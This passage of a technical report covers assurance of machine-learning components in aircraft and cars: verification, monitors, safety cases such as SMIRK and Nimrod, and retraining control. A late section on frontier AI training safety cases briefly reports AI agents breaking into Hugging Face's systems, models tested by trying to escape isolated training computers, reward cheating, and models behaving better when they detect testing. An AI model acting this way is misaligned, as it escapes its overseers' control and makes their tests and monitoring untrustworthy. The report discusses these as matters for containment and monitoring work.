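new error ≤ training error + √((ln *M* + 3) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of independent training examples. The term ln *M* is the price of choosing, since an algorithm with more models to choose from can more easily find one that fits the training data by luck.

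A model with 100 weights, stored in 8 bits each, could take 2⁸⁰⁰ forms. With a million examples, the gap is at most 1.7 percentage points, which is a useful bound. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each could take 2 to the power of 32 million forms, and the same formula gives a limit of about 330 percentage points. That bound is true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

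Researchers have found much tighter bounds than this one, but Galibert and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested a selection of them on aviation tasks. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. On some measures of network size, networks with worse values even generalised better. For a deep network, a large untouched test set is better evidence because nobody used it to choose the weights, so the error estimate needs no allowance for that choice. Both methods assume that the data resembles what the network will receive in service.

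### Formal verification of small networks

When a network has few inputs, engineers can sometimes prove that all its possible answers have a certain property. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Researchers trained networks to imitate it, and one property they check is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and getting closer.

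Each neuron in these networks passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once a solver has fixed which of these each neuron does, the network reduces to a linear formula and the property is easy to check. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes ACAS Xu among its benchmarks, with 45 networks of 300 neurons and five inputs each. The 186 checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

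Tools have become faster, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an explosion of work in the worst cases. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls formal verification intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, which is too sweeping if it includes approximate methods. Galibert and colleagues describe one such method, abstract interpretation, in which a tool follows ranges of values through the network. If the whole range of possible outputs is acceptable, the tool proves that the network meets the requirement. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The method handles larger networks than exact methods can, but it leaves more cases undecided.

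Some verification questions are still difficult even for networks of 300 neurons. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) estimates how likely an unsafe output is, given how often each input occurs. In its ACAS Xu tests, one rival method ran out of time on every network. Solvers can also contain bugs, so some produce a proof that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested this approach on six sets of small problems, and took from the competition only those where the proof-producing tool "reasonably scales".

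The most complete result is for a special case, in which a network replaces a lookup table. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu originally took its advice from a large table, which a network can compress. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes running the network on every entry in the table and recording each disagreement. A "safety net" then supplies the table's answer in those cases, so the combined system agrees with the table on every entry. The paper treats this as exhaustive testing against the requirements and maps the evidence to the objectives of aviation's draft ML standard.

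This works because a table already listed the right answer for every case. Engineers still need to validate the table itself, as the MCAS assessment shows. The approach suits functions like Collins's altitude adviser but not those that interpret camera images, because nobody has such a table for all possible images.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Test results apply only to situations like those tested, so an aircraft or car needs a way to detect when it is in a different one. Staff of EASA and Daedalean studied this problem in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), for a network that spots other aircraft. They write that performance on new data can be guaranteed only if the inputs fit the distribution identified during development, and they propose a monitor that checks this while the system runs.

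Some monitors compare the pattern of neuron outputs for a new image with the patterns from the training images. This may be a better use for the neuron measures than judging test sets. But if a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar images and the camera supplies ten images a second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The team will then have to require several flags in a row, which delays the warning. A monitor also misses errors on familiar-looking images. A team that wants credit for a monitor should test it like any other detector, with limits for both kinds of error.

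### Whether the deployed code computes the same thing

Most of this evidence concerns the trained model on a development computer. The aircraft runs a converted version on different hardware, and Cima and colleagues treat it as fundamental that performance guarantees still hold for that version. Checking that the installed code computes what the trained model computed is separate from checking that the trained model was right, and much easier.

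Valot and colleagues call the required match semantics preservation. The installed model need not give identical answers, but it must still pass every check the trained model passed. They distinguish four levels of detail at which engineers can specify a model:

- The mathematics alone.
- The number format, including what happens when a value is too large for it. In 8-bit integers, for example, 127 + 1 does not fit.
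- The exact order of operations. With three-digit rounding, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.
- The hardware that carries out each operation, at which point the two models' answers are identical.

More detail leaves less room for the answers to differ but takes more work, so engineers calculate how much difference they can accept. One of the paper's examples is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. The designers required it to explain at least 83 per cent of the variation in the true values, and the trained model explained 84.1 per cent. Because that margin was narrow, the installed model's answers could differ by at most 0.008. The limit for a second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, was 0.015.

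The table gives the largest difference found on 4,288 test samples for the first network and 2,000 for the second.

| Number format | Weight network (limit 0.008) | Load network (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
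| BF16, a less precise 16-bit floating-point format | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

Two of the verdicts on the load network look odd, because 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015. The paper may have truncated the figures instead of rounding them.

At full precision, the differences were thousands of times smaller than the limits, so conversion need not be a serious obstacle for networks like these. But the reduced formats ran only on an ordinary server, and both networks are far smaller than an image detector. The tools also could not translate part of the weight network, so an engineer rebuilt it by hand, which could introduce further errors.

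Engineers can compare two models' answers without knowing the helicopter's true weight, so they can do so on millions of unlabelled inputs, including ones outside the test set. Valot and colleagues used only the test set but warn that it may not be enough for this comparison.

### Which levels the evidence can support

If engineers apply aviation's target rates to a network's errors, as Pai does, the 3/*n* rule gives how much failure-free operation they would need. The last column uses Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

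| Severity of failure | DAL | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Level D is achievable now, because a few thousand independent trials can support the limit and DO-178C requires no structural coverage at that level, only tests that cover the high-level requirements.

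Level C is plausible for a network with a narrow operational design domain (ODD). An airline fleet could run the network for a year without acting on its output, but somebody would have to establish when it was wrong, and the fleet would have to start accumulating hours again after any retraining. In practice, a team would probably set a lower reliability requirement for the network and add a monitor or a second sensor. EASA's guidance and the draft ED-324 also go no higher than Level C.

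Testing cannot supply enough evidence at Levels A and B for either learned components or conventional software. Engineers accept conventional software at those levels because they can also read the design, trace each line to a requirement and use MC/DC to find code that the tests have not exercised properly. No method yet provides comparable evidence for a large perception network. Robustness proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of single images, and generalisation bounds for deep networks are inconclusive.

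The same arithmetic applies to cars, although ISO/PAS 8800 sets no cut-off. The evidence can be enough to justify a camera network that is allowed to err once in a few thousand encounters, provided that other parts of the car stop most of its errors from reaching the brakes.

The draft aviation standard excludes a small network from Levels A and B even if it agrees with a validated table on every entry. The usual objection to networks at those levels hardly applies in this case, because engineers have checked all the network's answers.

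## Arguing from evidence to a safety claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about a system. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. A team working on a car may have test results for every weather condition, a few robustness proofs and a monitor for unfamiliar images, but it still has to explain why this evidence makes the car safe enough. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. ISO 26262 requires one for safety-related electronics in cars.

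For DO-178C, a committee decided in advance which objectives would be enough for airborne software. With a safety case, the developer supplies the reasoning for one particular system. Safety cases suit learned components because no committee yet knows which objectives would be enough for them. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers also turned to safety cases when ordinary software first spread quickly into safety-related products.

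### The parts of an assurance case

Many teams draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where each box's shape shows its role in the argument. The table reuses the motorway braking example and its invented figures.

| Part | Shape in GSN | Motorway example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim (GSN calls it a goal) | Rectangle | The car brakes falsely at most once per 10 million hours |
| Context | Rounded box | Motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, on dry or wet roads without snow, at up to 130 km/h |
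| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about the two sensors that must agree before the car brakes |
| Sub-claim (also a goal) | Rectangle | The camera network raises at most one sustained false alarm per 1,000 hours |
| Evidence (GSN calls it a solution) | Circle | A log of 3,000 hours of test driving without a sustained false alarm |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The test drives resemble the driving that customers will do |

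The strategy also needs a sub-claim that the radar confirms at most one in 10,000 of the network's false alarms. The team had no practical way to test this directly. In GSN, the team would put a small diamond under the claim to mark it as unsupported, whereas the gap would be easy to overlook in a folder of test reports.

A critic can also challenge a single part of the argument. If all the test drives took place in summer, for example, the critic can challenge the assumption that they represent the conditions the car will face, and the team can see that the network's sub-claim and the top claim both depend on it.

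Writing such an argument takes a lot of effort, so engineers reuse good ones. Paterson and colleagues warn that an argument copied into a system it doesn't fit can be dangerous. They recommend argument patterns, which keep the structure and leave the details blank, as in "{component} raises at most {number} false alarms per {period}". The team has to fill each blank with facts about its own system.

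### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York have written a set of these patterns for ML, together with a process for producing the evidence. They call it Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) and published it in 2021. Each stage ends with one part of the safety argument. The other main inputs and outputs are:

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
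|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the ML component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | The allocated requirements | ML safety requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the data was made; validation results |
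| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The trained model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | ML safety requirements; the model; verification data | Verification results and a log of the tests |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its environment; operational scenarios | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour |

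Scoping comes first because engineers can infer little about safety from a model's performance until they know what the system does with its output. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector that reads a sign correctly but gets its location wrong. If the sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway, the car may stop abruptly on the main carriageway.

In stage 2, engineers translate the vehicle's requirements into ones that ML engineers can test, such as a maximum share of missed pedestrians. In stage 5, they test the model on data that had no influence on training. In stage 6, they check the model against the vehicle's requirements, because a model can meet every ML requirement and still be unsuitable for the vehicle.

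Teams are meant to repeat the stages. If verification shows that a detector fails in low sun, for example, the team goes back to stage 2 to tighten the robustness requirement and to stage 3 to collect more images.

The steps in AMLAS resemble EASA's W-shaped process, but a team using AMLAS finishes with an argument that somebody can dispute. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning that ends before release.

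### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders seldom see a complete one for an ML component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) aims to provide one for SMIRK, a function that brakes for pedestrians. The team, from a Swedish research institute, a university and four engineering companies, spent two years building SMIRK and published its code, data and safety case. They believed that nobody outside York had applied AMLAS so comprehensively. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

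The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, a gravel shoulder and green fields on either side. The day is clear, the sun is overhead, and the sensors are clean. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

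1. The radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. A monitor checks whether the object in the image looks unlike the training data.
4. Ordinary code applies some common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly.

If the object passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The hazard analysis found two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The system requirement is therefore that SMIRK starts to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

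The team derived requirements for the pedestrian detector from this, including 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres and at most 7 per cent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres. They took the 93 per cent from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked by trial and later by testing that it suited SMIRK. Neither figure comes from a calculation of acceptable harm, as Pai's limit for the taxiing aircraft does. The safety case can therefore show that SMIRK reaches 93 per cent accuracy, but it gives little reason to think that this is accurate enough to be safe.

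### SMIRK's data and monitor

The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable human figures. The team filmed each in 616 scenarios, varying the speed, direction and starting point, for a total of 4,928. It filmed another 100 scenarios with five simple shapes representing everything a car should not brake for. The images and their labels take up about 185 gigabytes.

The team kept the figures apart, so that the network could not score well by remembering them:

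| Dataset | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

One partner company led the development of the network and another led its verification. None of the verification engineers had worked on the network.

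The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small fraction of its size and then rebuilds it. It learned this from the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it. The team first gave the monitor the whole camera image, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or fog. A cone on the road altered too few pixels for the monitor to detect, so the team switched to the area around the detected object. The monitor was also unreliable at very close range, so SMIRK ignores it for objects less than 10 metres away.

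### SMIRK's test results

The verification data contained 208,884 images. These are the results for the detector alone and with the monitor switched on:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
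| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections. With the monitor, every figure was within its limit, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

One of those limits does not match the written requirement, which allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences. The limit used in the results is 3 per cent. With the monitor on, SMIRK scored 2.3 per cent, so it met the limit in the results but failed the requirement as written. Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may be just a slip in one of the documents.

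The monitor also did more harm than the pass marks suggest. Within 80 metres, it reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, about fourteen times as many. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. Borg and colleagues do not explain why, but the training data contained nobody in work clothes, so the monitor may have rejected him because he looked different from the people in that data.

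These misses amount to about 4 per cent of the construction worker's images, but the share of encounters affected could be higher. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter, so one bad image could stop the car from braking for the worker. Borg and colleagues log SMIRK's known weaknesses, as AMLAS requires. The log covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's problems at close range, but not the construction worker.

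The team then tested the complete function in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the construction worker in his four scenarios, and for none of the shapes. Even if the 26 runs with shapes were independent and representative, they would support only the claim that the ghost-braking rate is below about 11 per cent.

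In the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, someone ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second (nearly 60 km/h). Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement was to start braking in time, and SMIRK did so at the first opportunity. Probably no braking system could have prevented the faster collision, but somebody who reads only "passed" would not learn that it happened.

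### The size of the case and the team's lessons

AMLAS calls for 34 items, of which 12 are argument patterns and the arguments built from them. SMIRK needed all 34 for one function on an empty road, and Borg and colleagues stress how large its safety case still became. A car that must also handle traffic, night and rain would need many more requirements and far more data.

Borg and colleagues also report that a simulator is a poor source of non-pedestrian examples. Simulated scenes contain only what somebody puts in them, so they lack the bins, road signs and cows that a real camera would record by accident. The network learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the team added images of cylinders to the training data. How to write data requirements for such images remains an open question.

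The team also spent a lot of time explaining its scores. It counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and labelled boxes overlapped by at least 0.5, on the same scale that the runway sign classifier's monitor used. If the network found a pedestrian but drew the box too large, this counted as a false detection, even though the car would be right to brake. Coworkers found this hard to accept, and Borg and colleagues recommend internal training for anyone who has to read such results.

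Choosing the best model also involved a safety decision. The detector's software ranks models by a formula that, by default, gives 90 per cent of the weight to how tightly the boxes fit. The team replaced this formula with a simpler score that is easier to interpret. An ML engineer who keeps the default is also deciding which errors matter most, perhaps without realising it.

Lawyers were another obstacle. The partner companies did not want their names on anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. That is a serious loss for a safety case, because readers may need to ask whoever made a decision to explain it.

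### The Nimrod inquiry and Leveson's objection

Safety cases have failed on real aircraft. BAE Systems finished one in 2005 for the Nimrod, a large RAF surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot-air duct, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open when it handed the case over, and the company appointed as independent adviser did not check the work properly.

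The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that even careful engineers, when their employer asks them to argue that a system is safe, will look for evidence that it is and give less attention to evidence that it isn't. She recommended that they instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they would in a hazard analysis.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the crash. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and call them "risk cases". Other supporters have tried to build Leveson's approach into the case itself. Authors record each reason the argument might be wrong, called a defeater, and must then refute it or openly accept the remaining doubt. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, gives long lists of problems that authors must consider and also calls for independent assessment.

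SMIRK suggests that recording defeaters would help. An obvious doubt to record about any such monitor is that it may reject people wearing clothes that were not in its training data. An engineer who had to answer that doubt would probably have compared the results for each figure and noticed the one for the construction worker. The numbers were already in the published tables, but nothing in the process prompted anyone to look for them.

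Independent review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Nimrod safety case contained errors despite an independent adviser. SMIRK's case went through peer review at a journal, and the mismatch between 1 and 3 per cent is still in the paper. Reviewers need enough time and data to redo part of the work, and the freedom to reject a safety case without losing the contract.

### Whether safety cases make systems safer

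There is very little experimental evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Researchers have timed programmers working with and without trace links, but nobody appears to have compared the safety of the same system built by similar teams with and without a safety case. Such an experiment would be expensive, and serious failures are too rare for a small sample to show a difference. Industries that adopted safety cases usually did so after a disaster and changed much else at the same time, so their later safety records are weak evidence of what the safety cases achieved.

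Supporters of safety cases can fairly answer that nobody has run that experiment for DO-178C's objectives either, but this doesn't show that either approach works. A better argument is that safety cases make mistakes easier to find. Haddon-Cave could establish what the Nimrod's engineers had assumed because they had written it down, and an outsider can find the problems in SMIRK's results because the whole case is public. The benefit is smaller when a company keeps its case secret.

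### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, and its authors are 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If a single shared mistake would make them all false, and nothing else would make any of them false, the probability is 95 per cent. If no two can be false at once, it is 50 per cent. The authors seldom know which of these cases is closest to theirs, and the 95 per cent was probably a guess.

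Researchers have proposed many calculations that are more elaborate. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The researchers had mostly supported each calculation with one example that gave a plausible answer, and Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples that gave implausible answers.

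Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose criticisms of DO-178C appeared earlier, responded with an approach they call Assurance 2.0. They put less weight on one overall number and more on the quality of each step. Wherever possible, the sub-claims should together guarantee the claim above them, so that the remaining doubt lies in the evidence, where people can examine it. The authors also have to look for defeaters. For each piece of evidence *E*, they ask how much better it fits a true claim than a false one, for example with the ratio

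Pr(*E* | claim true) / Pr(*E* | claim false)

Suppose a good braking function has a 99 per cent chance of passing all 25 independent test scenarios. A poor one that misses one pedestrian in 20 would pass them all with probability 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent. The good function is about 3.6 times as likely to pass, so passing is useful but modest evidence that a function is good. If 99 per cent of good functions and 95 per cent of poor ones would pass a review of the documents, the ratio is only 1.04, and the review adds almost nothing, however long the report. These probabilities are guesses, but even rough ones can keep a team from filling its safety case with evidence that any system could produce.

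Assurance 2.0 makes a case harder to write, and its supporters have not shown by experiment that the resulting systems are safer.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Researchers have also proposed safety cases for general-purpose models, such as large language models. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four ways to argue that such a model will not cause a catastrophe:

- The model is not capable of causing one.
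- The developer's controls would stop it.
- The model can be trusted to behave well even though it could do harm.
- AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

The argument from inability is the easiest to support with tests. Later in 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for applying it to cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, picks test tasks that stand in for each, and, if the model scores poorly, argues that it adds little risk. The argument fails when a newer model does well on the tasks. The developer then has to rely on one of the other arguments, for which the evidence is much less developed.

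The York group responded in 2025 with the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. Under this approach, a safety case should cover the whole system in which people use the model, address issues such as privacy and fairness alongside safety, and build on established safety practice. AMLAS alone would not be enough, because Paterson and colleagues designed it for conventional ML components such as image classifiers and explicitly excluded generative models.

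*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written by three researchers at York, calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced models. It starts from the usual definition of a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". SMIRK's context can be described in a paragraph, but general-purpose models fit the definition badly because their users choose the context.

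### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

The newest proposal came in September 2026, two months after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

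According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment (training the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. Developers should not reward a model for cheating on its tasks. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Monitoring should pause a run automatically before it does harm. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training.

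*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The executives in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had gone further by introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. It also has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape from the isolated computers used for training. This is the search for faults that Leveson wanted, and a capable model's failure to escape is better evidence that the isolation works than a description of the firewall.

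So far the guidelines are mostly a list of precautions. To become a safety case, they would need a top claim that could turn out to be false, such as "no agent in this run will reach the live internet", and an argument that the precautions are enough to support it. Engineers would also want to know which single failure could defeat several precautions at once.

### What carries over from cars and aircraft

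This form of argument also works well for machine learning. It may suit a training run even better than a released model, because the developer controls the computers, knows how long the run will last and decides what the agents may access. Those limits can partly serve as an operational design domain (ODD).

Numerical safety targets do not transfer well to machine learning. The motorway team could start from an acceptable rate of collisions and divide it between two sensors. Nobody has an acceptable rate for agents breaking out of a training run, or a good way to divide such a rate between containment and monitoring.

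Test results are also harder to interpret. A fuel pump behaves the same way on a test rig as on an aircraft, but a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to stop a run if the rate exceeds a set threshold. If a model does behave differently under test, more tests of the same kind will not help, because they do not represent its behaviour in use.

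Airborne software also has an outside check that OpenAI's training runs lack. Company employees review much of the software, but the FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft. OpenAI's managers would have a veto over the company's training runs, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees its safety decisions, but no regulator has to accept the safety case before training continues.

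## Keeping evidence valid when the model changes

A safety case describes one version of a system. If SMIRK's developers retrained its pedestrian detector, the test results in the published case would come from a network that SMIRK no longer used. Aircraft and car makers handle this problem through configuration management. They record the exact version of every item in the product and change nothing without approval from someone authorized to give it.

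### How the two industries control a change

Under DO-178C, the team gives an identifier and a version to every item that matters, including requirements, source files, test cases and the compiler. At agreed points it declares a baseline, a set of versions that serves as the starting point for later work. After that, any change to a baselined item needs an approved change request.

Suppose pilots complain that the fuel pump starts too often in turbulence, and an engineer proposes lengthening the five-second timer to eight seconds. The change goes through these steps:

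1. The engineer files a problem report that names the affected version.
2. The team does a change impact analysis, which means working out which requirements, tests and claims the change puts in doubt. The trace links lead from requirement H-12 to L-31, the timer module and test T-77. Safety engineers also look at the 300 kg limit, because the tanks now have three more seconds to drift apart before the pump starts.
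3. A review board approves or rejects the change.
4. The programmer edits the timer. Testers change T-77 to use 7.9 and 8.1 seconds, and repeat older tests to check that nothing else has broken. Engineers call these regression tests.
5. The team declares a new baseline and updates the configuration index.

If the aircraft is already in service, a major change also needs the authority's approval. ISO 26262 calls for much the same steps in cars. UN Regulation 156, which applies in the European Union and Japan, requires carmakers to check whether each software update affects a system that authorities have approved.

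These steps are manageable because engineers can usually limit which parts of the system a change affects. The timer module has defined inputs and outputs, so they can show that the code for reading the gauges behaves as before and skip most of its tests.

### What an ML team must keep under control

An ML component has more items to control, and several of them are easy to overlook.

| Item | What can happen if nobody controls it |
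|---|---|
| Images | Somebody deletes a damaged folder that held most of the snow |
| Labels and labelling guide | Annotators follow different editions of the guide |
| Training and cleaning code | A revised script drops images that have no radar reading |
| Settings | A colleague repeats the training with a different step size |
| Random seed | The network starts from other weights and sees the images in another order |
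| Library versions | An update resizes images slightly differently |
| Hardware | Another processor rounds differently |
| Weights | The team cannot prove which network it tested |
| Test data and scoring code | The score changes although the network has not |

Recording the seed, the number from which software derives its "random" choices, does not guarantee that a second training run will produce the same weights. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow over thousands of training steps. A team therefore has to store the weights as well as their lineage.

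Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, show why scoring code belongs on the list. They tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of videos, one showing a physically possible scene and the other an impossible one. They ran every pair under four settings without changing the weights. They later found in an audit that their scoring code had been averaging in empty padding values. Fixing this raised accuracy only from 48.3 to 48.5 per cent, but 11 pairs changed category, and eight of those switched between right under all four settings and wrong under all four.

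A deliberate revision of the scoring then raised accuracy by 2.6 points, although the number of tests with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because the score counts only tests with a clear majority, and fewer tests had one after the revision. Altogether 214 tests changed category, 114 of them for the worse. Both revisions concern one model, and Huo and colleagues devised the comparison after seeing the effects, so the study doesn't establish how common such faults are. But a team comparing this month's score with last month's should at least confirm that the same code produced both.

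### Why retraining is hard to contain

Retraining can change every weight, so engineers have no module boundary to rely on, as they do with the fuel timer.

ML researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Average scores hide these flips because

new accuracy − old accuracy = share newly right − share newly wrong

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured negative flips, the cases an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong, on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. The new model had to learn extra categories as well as the original ones. In one comparison, error on the original categories fell from 25.6 to 22.3 per cent, but 6.1 per cent of the test images in those categories went from right to wrong. Overall error fell only because about 9.4 per cent went from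 wrong to right.

Their remedy adjusts training so that the old categories keep a wider margin over the new ones, and makes the new network imitate the old one where the old one was right. With a smaller network, this reduced negative flips from 9.2 to 6.1 per cent and left the overall error almost unchanged. The reduction is useful, but on about one image in 16 the new model was still wrong where the old one had been right.

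Engineers could retest fewer cases if they could predict which results will change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available while a language model runs and found none that predicts these changes in general. A team that retrains an image detector should probably assume it has to retest broadly.

### Five hundred corrected labels

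In this invented example, a reviewer finds that annotators labelled 500 roadside posts as pedestrians in the training images for a car's pedestrian detector. The team corrects the labels, retrains with the same code and settings, and tests the old and new models on the same 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. The requirement is to detect at least 90 per cent in each kind of light.

| Light | Encounters | Old model detects | New model detects |
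|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 8,730 (97.0%) | 8,820 (98.0%) |
| Dusk | 500 | 470 (94.0%) | 445 (89.0%) |
| Night | 500 | 460 (92.0%) | 465 (93.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,660 (96.6%) | 9,730 (97.3%) |

The overall score rises, but the new model fails the requirement at dusk. It may have learned to ignore dark upright shapes, which is what pedestrians look like in poor light, but nobody can confirm that by reading the weights.

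Suppose that at dusk 40 encounters went from detected to missed and 15 went from missed to detected. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 comparisons, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The team can make this calculation only if it keeps the result for every encounter, because the two percentages don't show how many encounters flipped.

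The change impact analysis might look like this:

| Evidence or claim | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and ASIL | Still valid | The car's function and the harm from a failure are the same |
| Check that the images cover the ODD | Still valid | The team added and removed no images |
| Tests of the radar alone | Still valid | The radar has not changed |
| Tests of the image-resizing code | Still valid | The code and its libraries are the same versions |
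| Label checks | Rerun | The same mistake may occur elsewhere, including in the test set |
| Detection results for every condition | Rerun | They describe the old weights |
| Robustness tests and proofs | Rerun | They describe the old weights |
| Comparison of trained and installed models | Rerun | The team must convert the new weights |
| Log of false alarms | Rerun | The new model may react to different objects |
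| Overlap between camera and radar errors | Rerun | The camera's misses have moved |
| Braking tests with the whole car | Rerun | The brakes depend on the detector |
| Claim: the detector is good enough at dusk | Review | The new result contradicts it |
| Claim: camera and radar seldom miss the same pedestrian | Review | It depends on the new overlap figures |
| Claim: the car brakes in time throughout its ODD | Review | It depends on both claims above |

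If the team saved the camera images, it can rerun the false-alarm log by replaying them through the new network instead of driving thousands of hours again. This works because the network's output depends only on its input. If the test set also contains posts labelled as pedestrians, the old score was wrong too, and the team has to score both models again.

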